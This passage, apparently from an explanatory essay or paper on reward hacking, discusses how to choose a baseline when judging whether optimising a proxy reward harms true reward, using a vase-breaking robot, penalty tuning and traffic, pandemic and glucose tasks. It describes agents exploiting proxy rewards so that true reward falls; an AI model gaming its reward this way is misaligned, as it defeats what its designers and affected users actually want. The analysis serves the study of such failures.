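Someone deciding whether to deploy a system should compare it with what would happen without it, which may differ from what would happen if the system did nothing. If the room would stay untidy without a robot, the alternative is worth 0. If the family would do what the imitator does, the alternative is worth 1.9 minus the effort it takes them. A diabetic patient who turns down a new insulin controller will keep using the old one, not go without insulin. A social network has to show posts in some order, so the alternative to one ranking is another. Marklund and colleagues' later definition of catastrophe suits this decision because it is based on what would happen if nobody deployed the agent.

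Deciding whether to withdraw a system can require a separate experiment from deciding whether to introduce it. On X, the effects of switching the algorithm on would have been a poor guide to the effects of switching it off.

A developer who wants to tune a working model further would naturally use the current model as the baseline, as Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does. The choice of baseline also determines how much tuning is acceptable. Suppose the developer starts from the imitator and uses the penalty common for language models, which reweights the actions as in Goldilocks' Law. As the pressure λ rises from zero, the true reward rises from 1.9 to about 2.27, then falls back to 1.9 at λ = 1.2 and to 0 at λ = 3, and approaches −1 after that. A developer who wants to do no worse than the current model has to stop by λ = 1.2. One who compares with waiting could continue to λ = 3, and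 one who compares with uniform random action on the four-item list would never have to stop.

Doing no worse than the current model is a modest standard if the current model is bad. A language model that learned harmful dispositions from its pretraining text can meet this standard and still have them.

A baseline of uniformly random action is relevant to few practical decisions, because nobody is choosing between a robot that takes the shortcut and one that acts at random and breaks the vase a quarter of the time. It is more useful for checking whether an agent has learned anything.

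Testing whether optimisation itself does harm requires comparing the same system before and after training, and the result depends on where the system starts. Training on the robot's proxy raises the true reward from −2 to −1 if the robot starts by acting at random, but lowers it from 1.9 to −1 if it starts as the imitator. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues started training from the reference policy, so the falls in their table show what training changed.

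A fall in the true reward after training doesn't by itself show that the proxy was at fault. MuZero ended up far below random play in Skiing even with a correct reward, because it had failed to learn. Two more runs can separate the causes. One trains the same starting policy in the same way on the true reward, where a designer can measure it. In the traffic task that run reached −0.93 thousand, so the training method worked and the proxy caused the jam. The other run uses an uninformative reward, such as coin tosses. If the true reward also falls in that run, at least part of the harm comes from the training procedure, and a better proxy wouldn't remove that part.
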